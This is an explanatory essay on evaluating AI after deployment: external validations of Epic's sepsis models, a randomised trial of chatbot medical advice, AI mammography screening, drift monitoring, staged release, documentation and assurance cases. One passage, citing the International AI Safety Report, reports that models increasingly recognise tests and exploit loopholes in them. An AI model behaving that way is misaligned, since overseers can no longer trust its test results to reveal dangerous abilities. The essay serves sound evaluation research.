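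Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that build the models. OpenAI chose the 20 categories, wrote the graders and decided which conversations to count. It published a failed hypothesis and a 21-fold error, which makes the rest more believable, but readers can't know what it left out. Anthropic has acknowledged that companies publish much of their work on alignment testing late or not at all. Outsiders can make their own forecasts from public chats, but to check them they would need the real rates after release, which only the developer can measure.

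## What trials and monitoring show after deployment

Once people use a model, researchers can count its successes and failures instead of predicting them. In an external validation, they run the model at a site that had no part in building it and compare its outputs with what happened there. In a randomised trial, they choose at random who uses the model, as in a drug trial. Monitoring tracks how the model performs in ordinary use for as long as people rely on it. A hospital would want all of this evidence about its alarm, because even an accurate alarm may not help anyone, and any benefit may not last.

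### A sepsis model at another hospital

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of the people who die in American hospitals have it. More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model before outsiders had tested it properly.

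*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet. At Michigan the AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

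Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the septic patients the model flagged. It flagged only 183 septic patients whom doctors had not treated in time, about one for every 38 stays with an alert. The cases it missed also look less alarming because 60% of those patients received timely antibiotics, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

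Epic disputed the study. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explains that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. He does not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use and ignored any score that came after a doctor had acted.

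This is a failure of the third step in the hospital's list of steps from test to use, because the score measured something other than what the decision depended on. Testing the model on more patients with Epic's definition of sepsis would have confirmed the higher figure. The Michigan team could find the problem because it chose its own definition as well as its own patients.

### What the revised model has shown

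Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hospital trains this version on its own records, and it uses Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, starting when each system switched it on. To compare the four, they set the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it had a chance to predict.

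| Health system | AUC | Threshold score (0 to 100) | Flagged visits that involved sepsis | Sepsis cases with no usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. Epic's own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were fairly accurate. But the same score means different things at different hospitals, so a hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. The model did worst at the two university centres that treat the most complicated patients. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a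 similar pattern for Epic's model at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

The study left out the patients in the last column of the table. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, and some patients already have sepsis by then. If they counted as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%. It may be unfair to count them against the model, since their sepsis had nearly developed when they arrived. Still, a hospital that planned its staffing around the 60% would find that the model caught fewer cases than expected.

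Results also depend on what the researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the revised model when each hospital stay counts once, and 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. A patient may receive dozens of scores, and in the per-stay analysis one high score at any time before sepsis begins counts as a success. In the per-prediction analysis, there were roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital that wants a list of patients to watch could use the per-stay figure, but the per-prediction figure is closer to what nurses would experience if they had to go to the bedside for every high score.

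Wong and colleagues tested four models, each tuned locally, so a fifth hospital would be relying on Epic's method to produce a good model rather than on any model they tested. Tuning can make a large difference. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth whose AUC was only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries at a new site but rose to 0.75 after researchers refitted it to local data.

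Hospitals don't necessarily stop using a model after a bad result is published. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised version of its sepsis model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. TechTarget reports that a review of 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools put the sepsis model's average AUC at 0.65. None of these figures measures whether fewer patients die where the model is in use, and Wong and colleagues say their study was not designed to find out.

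### When people use an accurate model badly

Randomised trials can test whether people make better decisions with a model than without it. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran one with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

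When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

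On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with users, compared with 94.9% when they were given the full scenario. One reason is that users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

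About half of the remaining successes were lost between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than the models at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted this. Scores on medical exam questions about the same topics had almost no correlation with how well participants did. Replacing each participant with a language model playing the patient didn't help much either. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results varied less and correlated only weakly with those of real people. Forecasts from replayed conversations would have had a similar limitation, because a chat log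 doesn't record what the user decided afterward.

The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully than someone who has only read about one. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The trial therefore can't show how badly today's chatbots advise the public, but on the fourth step from test to use, it does show that a model's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to what people achieve with it. Bean and colleagues cite a study with a similar result for doctors, in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

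### A trial with a good result

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, a model scored each mammogram, sent it to one or two radiologists, and helped them detect suspicious areas. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers enrolled 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the group with the usual double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

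AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports earlier results from the trial, in which radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, without more false alarms. Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, since screening also picks up some that would never have harmed anyone. The trial's main paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore looks at interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening, so an AI system that made radiologists careless should increase their number.

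HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives an interval cancer rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so AuntMinnie's headline has the result backwards. But the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 women with AI and 93 without, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about two times in five if the true rates were equal. The researchers designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests only whether the new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, and they found that it was not. This is enough to justify using the AI, because it saves so much work.

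Several things made success more likely here than in the trial of chatbots. The AI received a complete mammogram, whereas the chatbots received only what each user chose to type. Trained radiologists used the AI's output within a routine they knew well, and the women didn't have to interpret anything. Results might differ in another country with different radiologists or equipment.

Good evidence of this kind takes a long time to gather. Interval cancers take up to two years to appear, and The Lancet published the result in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined. If the developer has updated the model in the meantime, somebody has to show that the old evidence still applies.

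### How monitoring works

A validation or a trial describes a particular period. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually an unstated one, because patients, treatments and measuring equipment change. Gradual change of this kind, and the loss of accuracy it causes, is called drift. To notice it, the hospital would have to monitor its alarm:

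1. Record every output, with the data behind it and the version of the model.
2. Find out what happened to each patient.
3. Compare the results with those the hospital expected.
4. Investigate when the difference is too large to be chance, and switch the alarm off if necessary.

*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes comparing each prediction with its outcome when the outcome becomes known, as economic forecasters have long done.

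How soon the hospital notices a problem depends on how many outcomes it collects. Suppose the alarm's accuracy falls from 74% at installation to 69%. The hospital needs roughly 500 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, using a test that wrongly reports a drop 5% of the time when there is none. At 100 patients a week, this takes five weeks. If the drop affects only dialysis patients, and the hospital sees two of them a week, collecting 500 outcomes from them takes nearly five years.

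Checking more often raises the risk of false alarms. If the hospital ran a separate test each week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 93% chance of at least one in a year. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm would reduce that risk, but the hospital would then take longer to notice a real decline.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes monitoring as the statistical problem of estimating the risk that a system is breaking a stated limit. Somebody first has to state the limit, which brings back part of the problem of writing a specification. The paper's example is COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that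 a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for every group. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect system generally can't meet both standards. More data would therefore not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the system was supposed to do.

Limited access is another obstacle. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a developer's own staff can examine everything, while outside researchers can usually only give a system inputs and observe its outputs. Users notice failures that neither group thought to look for, but they can't tell how common those failures are.

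### When the model changes the outcomes it predicts

A hospital can misread its own data even if it records everything. Suppose an AI alarm flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help, and nurses prevent 20 of those cases. The records will show that only 20 of the 100 deteriorated, so the alarm will look half as accurate as it is because nurses acted on it. If the vendor retrains the alarm on these records, the new version will learn that such patients are fairly safe and may stop flagging them.

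Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as possibly infected only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt them to do both for a patient they would not otherwise have suspected of having an infection. If that patient's organs are failing for a reason other than infection, the records will still show a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the revised model's measured accuracy. They think the effect was limited because recorded sepsis did not become more common after the switch and the old version had already been raising alerts at all four sites.

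Under the same definition, if the model gives no alert and the doctors also overlook the infection, the patient never counts as a sepsis case because nobody orders antibiotics. The mistake therefore doesn't lower the measured accuracy. Human reviewers could find some of these patients by reading a random sample of records from people who had no alert. This is slow and expensive, but without it the hospital learns mostly about cases that somebody noticed.

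*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends cluster-randomised trials as one remedy. These trials randomly choose which wards or hospitals use the model and compare them with the rest. A simpler option is to run the alarm silently for a few months, recording its scores without showing them to anyone. The scores then can't influence treatment, so the hospital can compare them fairly with patients' outcomes. But a silent run doesn't show how nurses respond to the alarm, and it is hard to arrange once staff depend on a model. After the switch, the four health systems could run only the old version silently because they needed the new one for patient care.

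### Crash reports and crash rates

People often use monitoring data from self-driving cars to decide which company's cars are safest. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that most of this data can't support that comparison. For years California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and every "disengagement", when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. A company could reduce its disengagements per mile by testing on easier roads. The reports also left out driving in other states and on private land, and California has since changed the rules, so even one company's figures are hard to compare over time.

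The American regulator NHTSA requires companies to report crashes. The reports help identify new dangers, but they don't include the number of miles driven. A company that reports 50 crashes may be safer than one that reports 10 if it drives ten times as far. Several reports may describe the same crash, early ones may be incomplete, and some companies learn about more of their crashes than others do. More reports would not fix these faults, because the system doesn't collect the missing information.

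Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues that compared crashes involving Waymo's taxis with estimates for human drivers. Over 7.14 million driverless miles, the taxis had far fewer crashes with injuries per mile than the human estimate.

Whether a driverless taxi appears safer than human drivers can depend on which drivers researchers compare it with. Suppose people crash four times per million miles on city streets and once per million on motorways, and drive equally far on both. Their average is 2.5. A taxi that never leaves the city and crashes three times per million miles is then 20% worse than the average driver but 25% better than people on the same streets. The second comparison is the relevant one for a passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and an ordinary one across town. Under RAVE, a published checklist for such studies, researchers should match location,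 type of road and driving conditions, and count the same kinds of crash for the taxi and the human drivers. Matching the kinds of crash is hard because people may not report minor scrapes that the taxi's sensors would record.

The study is good evidence about injuries but almost none about deaths, because it covers only 7.14 million miles. At the American death rate, human drivers would be involved in about 0.08 deaths over that distance. Even if the taxis were involved in no deaths, their true death rate could be almost 40 times the human rate by the rule of three. Waymo's researchers later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles, still well short of the 275 million that a claim about deaths would need.

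Only the operator has the complete mileage and sensor records, so the people best able to carry out the comparison are employed by the company being assessed. Lin and colleagues don't think this invalidates the results, but they ask companies to disclose their definitions and choice of baseline and, where possible, to let independent researchers repeat the analysis.

### Faults that only service reveals

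Self-driving taxis can have a low crash rate and still have a serious fault. In December 2025 Waymo issued a software recall because its taxis had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded some of the incidents. Comparing crash rates would not have revealed the fault, because illegally passing a bus doesn't count as a crash unless the taxi hits someone.

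Recalls therefore help find particular faults, but they are weak evidence of how common faults are. For example, most of the recalled AI medical devices lacked clinical validation, but about 44% of the devices in Hayes's count had no clinical study. If testing made no difference to recalls, roughly 44% of recalled devices would also lack a study. If 55% of them lacked one, that would be only slight evidence that testing prevents recalls, while 90% would be much stronger evidence.

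A device may have no recalls because it is safe or because nobody is checking it. A device used in thousands of hospitals has more chances to fail, and more people who might notice, than one used in a single clinic. A company that monitors its product carefully may also recall it sooner than a careless competitor whose device has the same fault.

### The evaluation gap

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, describes an "evaluation gap" in which tests before release do not reliably predict how general-purpose AI will perform in practice. It warns that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

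The medical evidence suggests that the gap varies widely. It was large for Epic's first sepsis model and for the chatbots, but small for the revised sepsis model, whose developer had adopted a better definition of the outcome. In those cases the gap came from the choice of outcome and from the people using the models, not from any model acting to influence its score. This suggests that making tests harder to recognise would remove only part of the gap.

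Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but people may come to serious harm while governments wait for conclusive evidence. Companies and hospitals face a similar choice about releasing a model. A common compromise is staged release, in which a small group uses the model first and access expands only if the results are good.

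### When staged release is fair

A staged release uses the people in its early stages to learn things that benefit those who come later. Whether this is fair depends partly on what the organisation could have learned without them. If it could run the alarm silently for three months but puts it straight onto a ward, it exposes patients to mistakes it could have found without putting them at risk. Fairness also depends on the care patients would otherwise receive. If overworked nurses currently check patients twice a day, piloting an unproven alarm may leave those patients no worse off, provided the nurses keep up their checks.

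Unlike passengers, pedestrians can't refuse to take part in a trial of driverless taxis on their streets. When people can't refuse, a trial has to be justified on grounds other than consent, such as permission from a public authority that answers to them, a low risk and a prospect that they too will benefit. Testing a car in one neighbourhood so that a company can sell rides in another is harder to defend.

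Ethics rules can make the more careful way of introducing an alarm look riskier. A hospital that randomly assigns wards to use an alarm is doing research and will usually need a review board's approval. A hospital that switches the alarm on everywhere may not need approval, though it exposes more patients and learns less. The review boards at Wong and colleagues' four sites waived consent because the study only reused existing records. The waiver covered the research, not the alarm, which was already part of ordinary care. If a hospital is going to install an alarm anyway, introducing it ward by ward in random order seems fairer than doing so everywhere at once.

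A deployment stage is also hard to justify if it exposes people to risk without showing whether the next stage is safe. Lin and colleagues recommend deciding before release which claim the data should support and what to record, because information about exposure may be impossible to recover later. The organisation should also decide in advance which results would make it stop the deployment.

The size of each stage should depend on what the last one showed. If n patients have used the alarm without serious harm, the rule of three puts the rate of harm at no more than 3/n. Expanding to m new patients could then harm up to

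3m/n

of them on average without contradicting the evidence. After 1,000 patients without harm, a stage with 2,000 more could harm up to six, and a stage with 100,000 could harm up to 300. This is a cautious upper limit, and the true number may well be zero. But it shows why a successful small pilot doesn't justify an immediate national rollout.

An organisation also has to be able to act on what the model reports. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large public school system. One estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs, and the other looks for signs of reading difficulty in recordings of their speech. Both models worked well enough to try, but neither had moved beyond limited use, mostly for reasons other than accuracy. Before allowing wider use of the speech model, reviewers wanted rules on who could see a child's risk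 score, safeguards against stigma, and a way to refer children for help. If a school labels a child as at risk but has nobody to send the child to, the pilot exposes the child to stigma without providing the help that was supposed to justify it.

Legara and colleagues sort such gaps by whether they should stop a project, limit it to a pilot or require closer monitoring. They set no numerical thresholds, and two projects are not enough to show that their approach prevents failures.

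Staged release works best when failures are frequent enough to appear early and mild enough to correct, as when a chatbot invents a reference. It works less well for a model whose worst failure is very rare but could kill many people. Small stages will probably not reveal that failure, and its first occurrence may be the disaster they were meant to prevent.

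## Documentation and the argument for approval

Somebody has to approve even a small hospital pilot of the alarm. That person has rarely watched the developers at work, so they have to judge the alarm from the vendor's documents. For a model built by trial and error, these documents have to show how the developers arrived at it as well as how it scored.

### What the record has to contain

For the alarm, a useful record would have these entries:

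- Data sources: which hospitals and years the patient records come from, which patients the vendor left out, and how it decided that a patient had "deteriorated".
- Variants tried: all 200 alarms with their settings and scores, including those the vendor gave up on.
- Uses of the test set: every occasion on which somebody scored a model on the 1,000 patients, and whether the result affected what the team did next.
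- Selection rule: how the vendor picked the winner, and when it settled on that rule.
- Known failures: the patients and conditions for which the alarm does badly.
- Intended use: which wards, which measurements, who answers the alarm, and what nobody should use it for.

The vendor should write these entries during development. Someone who reconstructs the log after choosing a winner will remember the successful experiments better than the failed ones, and has a motive to omit some of the failures. Software can record every training run and score automatically. The vendor can also give a dated copy of the log to the hospital or an auditor before the final test, so that nobody can quietly change the selection rule afterwards.

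### How leaving out the variants changes a score

Suppose the hospital will accept the alarm only if it can be 95% confident that the true accuracy is at least 80%. The vendor's brochure reports 85% accuracy on 1,000 held-out patients. The hospital could be right to accept or reject the alarm on that figure, depending on how the vendor selected the model.

| What the record shows | What the 85% guarantees | Decision |
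|---|---|---|
| One alarm, scored once | At least 80.7% | Accept |
| 200 alarms, all fixed before the vendor scored any | At least 78.3% | Reject |
| 200 alarms, each revised after the last score | Nothing useful | Reject |
| Nothing about variants | Unknown | None possible |

The score passes if the vendor tried at most three variants and fails if it tried more. A brochure that leaves out the number of variants therefore omits a fact that could reverse the hospital's decision, even though everything in it is true.

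The vendor could reply that its alarm variants are too similar to inflate the score this much. It can support that claim only if it kept each variant's answer for each patient, so that a statistician can check how often the variants made the same mistakes.

If the vendor chose the winning alarm using other patients and scored only that alarm on these 1,000, the first row of the table applies, so the log of test-set uses is even more important than the count of variants. The log should also cover other teams in the company, which may have tuned earlier products on the same patients.

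### Whether explaining the choices supports reliability

Ratti and Graves argue that a regulator should know what a model's developers did and why. They accept London's demand for rigorous testing but question his comparison of medical models with drugs, because a drug is a treatment, whereas a model is an instrument doctors use, like a stethoscope, and people design instruments for a purpose. To show that an instrument suits its purpose, its makers have to show that it works and explain how its design helps it work. They therefore want developers to describe every stage, from choosing the problem to monitoring the finished model, and to give reasons for the choices that affected the result.

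The reasons matter because technical considerations often leave a choice open. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 test patients deteriorated. One variant catches 45 of them and raises 200 false alerts, while another catches 35 and raises 50 false alerts. The first classifies 79.5% of patients correctly and the second 93.5%. A vendor that keeps the most accurate variant will choose the second, which misses three times as many deteriorating patients. Whether it is the better alarm depends on how the harm of missing a patient compares with the harm of a false alert. That is a value judgement, and a hospital that reads only "selected for accuracy" may not notice that the vendor has made it.

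Ratti and Graves find such judgements at every stage. Removing poor-quality records makes the training data cleaner, but it may also remove patients from underserved areas, whose records are more likely to have gaps. They argue that attention to the choice of data in the pneumonia case would have revealed that the network's predictions depended on the care patients were already receiving.

An obvious objection is that a full record can describe a bad model. A vendor could list all 200 variants, give an honest reason for every choice and still sell an alarm that misses half the patients in danger. Another vendor could find an excellent alarm by chance and keep no notes. Trial and error also makes reasons harder to give. For many choices, the only honest reason is that the variant scored higher, and there may be no reason at all for a random seed. If a regulator insists on reasons, some developers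 will make them up.

Ratti and Graves still regard performance tests as fundamental and don't claim that a record can replace them. They admit that they drew their list of values from their own experience and described development as if one person made every decision. Their claim is strong if it means that the record lets a regulator judge how much to trust the tests. It is much weaker if it means that well-documented models work better, because Ratti and Graves give philosophical reasons for this but no data.

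### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Developers have standard forms for some of this information. A datasheet describes a dataset, including why its creators made it, what it contains, how they gathered and cleaned the data, and who maintains it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the form in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), taking the idea from the sheets that come with electronic components. A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), briefly summarizes a trained model's intended use, evaluation data, results for different groups of people and known limits. A system card covers a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. AI companies publish them with major releases, and some run to hundreds of pages.

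These forms describe the finished product better than the search that led to it. The standard model card has no heading for how many variants the developers tried or how many times they used the test set, so a hospital could receive a fully completed model card and still be in the last row of the table. A datasheet comes closer to documenting the search, since it has a question about what people have already used the data for.

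Most model cards are incomplete. *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards Characterizes Documentation Practice in AI* (2024) covers Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that fewer than half the models had a card. Developers usually filled in the section on training but often left out the sections on evaluation and limitations, which a buyer needs most.

Public documentation for medical devices is no better. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 items, such as the source of the data and the model's accuracy. The average score was 3.3. Summaries published after the FDA issued principles of good practice in 2021 scored only about 0.9 points higher, and more than half of the 1,012 summaries gave no measure of performance. The FDA sees far more than the public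 summary, so a low score doesn't mean its reviewers lacked the information, but a hospital comparing two alarms usually has only the summary.

The average score in the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which rates companies that build large general-purpose models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, found that the developers of 25 of the 30 agents it covers had disclosed no results from internal safety tests. All these studies check whether developers published information, which is easier than checking whether the information was true.

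### The assurance case

A completed form leaves readers to work out for themselves whether the model is good enough. In an assurance case, the developer has to explain why it is. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries, where a safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. The writer divides one broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on a piece of evidence. Someone who disagrees can then point to the claim or the evidence that fails.

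AMLAS, the University of York's method for learned models, divides this work into six stages. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives a reusable pattern of argument for each stage. Borg and colleagues used the method for SMIRK, their pedestrian detector. AMLAS suits the alarm better than it suits an agent, because it deals mainly with models that developers train on labelled examples before use. It covers only the learned component, so the hospital itself has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

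One branch of the hospital's case concerns missed patients. Suppose nurses on their rounds now catch 70% of deteriorating patients at least an hour before they need intensive care, and the hospital wants to catch 90%.

1. Scope. The hazard is that a patient deteriorates and nobody comes in time. AMLAS counts people and other safeguards as part of the system, so the rounds reduce what the alarm has to do. Of every 100 such patients the rounds miss 30, and the hospital will accept missing 10. The alarm must therefore lead to timely help for 20 of those 30, or two thirds.
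2. Requirements. The team turns this into something it can measure: among patients whom the rounds miss, the alarm sounds at least an hour before they need intensive care in two thirds of cases. Doctors then check the definition. Actual transfers would be a poor measure of need, because admission depends partly on how many beds are free, so two doctors judge from the records when each patient first needed intensive care.
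3. Data. The records have to include nights, dialysis patients and wards that measure blood pressure twice a day. The hospital keeps one set that the developers never see.
4. Learning. The vendor logs its 200 variants and chooses one by a rule it has written down.
5. Verification. The hospital runs the chosen alarm on 300 past patients from the set it kept back, all of whom the rounds had missed. It sounds in time for 225 of them, or 75%. With a margin of 7.8 points, the lower limit is 67.2%, just above two thirds.
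6. Deployment. The hospital connects the alarm to its monitors and tests the whole arrangement. Nurses respond in time to 90% of the alerts.

The branch fails at the sixth stage, although the model passed its own test. If nurses respond to nine alerts in ten, the 67.2% that the hospital can rely on falls to 60.4%. With the rounds included, the hospital can be confident of catching only about 88% of deteriorating patients, below its target of 90%. It could try to support the claim by testing the alarm on more patients to narrow the margin, but it would need more than 21,000 patients whom the rounds had missed. Sending every unanswered alert to a second nurse would be much cheaper.

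The vendor's log affects the fifth stage too. If it showed that the vendor had used the same 300 patients to choose among its variants, the margin would be 12.2 points and the lower limit 62.8%, so the model would fail its own test as well.

### Confirmation bias and stated defeaters

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to be approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and that they missed the hazard behind the fire. An independent adviser failed to check their work properly. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has suggested that the writers should try to show that a system is unsafe.

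A less drastic remedy is to write the reasons for doubt into the case. Engineers call such a reason a defeater. For the branch on missed patients, the hospital might list these:

- Nurses come to depend on the alarm and shorten their rounds, which then catch fewer than 70%. The hospital measures what the rounds catch before and during the pilot.
- Doctors had already begun treatment when the alarm sounded. Reviewers check the time of the first treatment in the 225 successes.
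- Some of the 300 patients were also in the vendor's training data. The hospital compares dates and identifiers.
- The vendor updates the alarm. The case lapses until somebody has tested the new version.

For each defeater, the hospital decides in advance what result would make it withdraw the claim. A defeater that nobody has investigated stays on the list, where an approver can see it. The list can include only doubts that somebody thought of, so it helps if the people who write it gain nothing from approval.

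Another objection is that developers can write the requirements to fit the model. AMLAS lets a team reconsider its requirements when a model fails verification. Sometimes this is right, for instance if doctors conclude that half an hour's warning would be enough. But a vendor whose best alarm catches 62% of the missed patients could lower the target to 60%, and its case would then look sound. In this example, the target of two thirds guards against this because the hospital set it, and didn't base it on any model's score. Whoever set that target should approve any change to it, and the team should test the alarm again on patients whose data it hasn't used.

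Developers may also judge their own models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards for powerful models, top management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. These people know the models well, but they all belong to the company that wants to release them.

US bank supervisors call the remedy "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines it as critical analysis by objective experts. The challengers need the expertise to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get changes made. An outside consultant whom the vendor pays, and who sees only the documents the vendor selects, may have the expertise but not the independence or standing. The hospital's own doctors have standing and know the wards but may lack the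 statistical knowledge, so the hospital will probably need several people to meet all three requirements.

### What bank supervisors ask for

The idea of effective challenge became standard in American banking through SR 11-7, guidance from 2011. The three federal bank regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text still recommends that banks examine a model's main design choices, assumptions and data, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it. The first recommendation is close to what Ratti and Graves want from medical developers.

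The new guidance is weaker on documentation. The 2011 text required a bank's records to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, its limits and its main assumptions. The 2026 text instead has a short paragraph on the benefits of adequate documentation, such as continuity of operations and easier tracking of recommendations and exceptions. The new guidance is also not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

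Banks often buy models whose code and data the vendor keeps secret. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve still expects them to learn how a bought model was designed and what data was used to build it, and to compare its outputs with actual outcomes. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is finished, provided the bank pays closer attention to the model's limits and considers controls such as restricted use.

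The guidance excludes generative AI, including language models, and AI agents. The OCC addressed these on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the framework's six groups of topics. One group covers evidence that a bank's controls work, including independent challenge, audits and documentation. Examiners are to judge a system by what could go wrong and whether the bank could reverse it. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need more scrutiny than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework adds no requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

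For agents, the relevant record includes both how developers built the system and what it did in use. The practices that National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* draws from the framework include keeping enough records to reconstruct an agent's significant actions. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that American regulators were already asking banks in October whether they could track and audit their agents' decisions.

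*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have their own list of questions, documents and risk levels for inspecting AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has asked for advice on how examiners can tell banks' careful AI experiments from unsafe ones, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. One way would be to check a log of what the bank tried and the limits it set beforehand.

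### Medical and European rules

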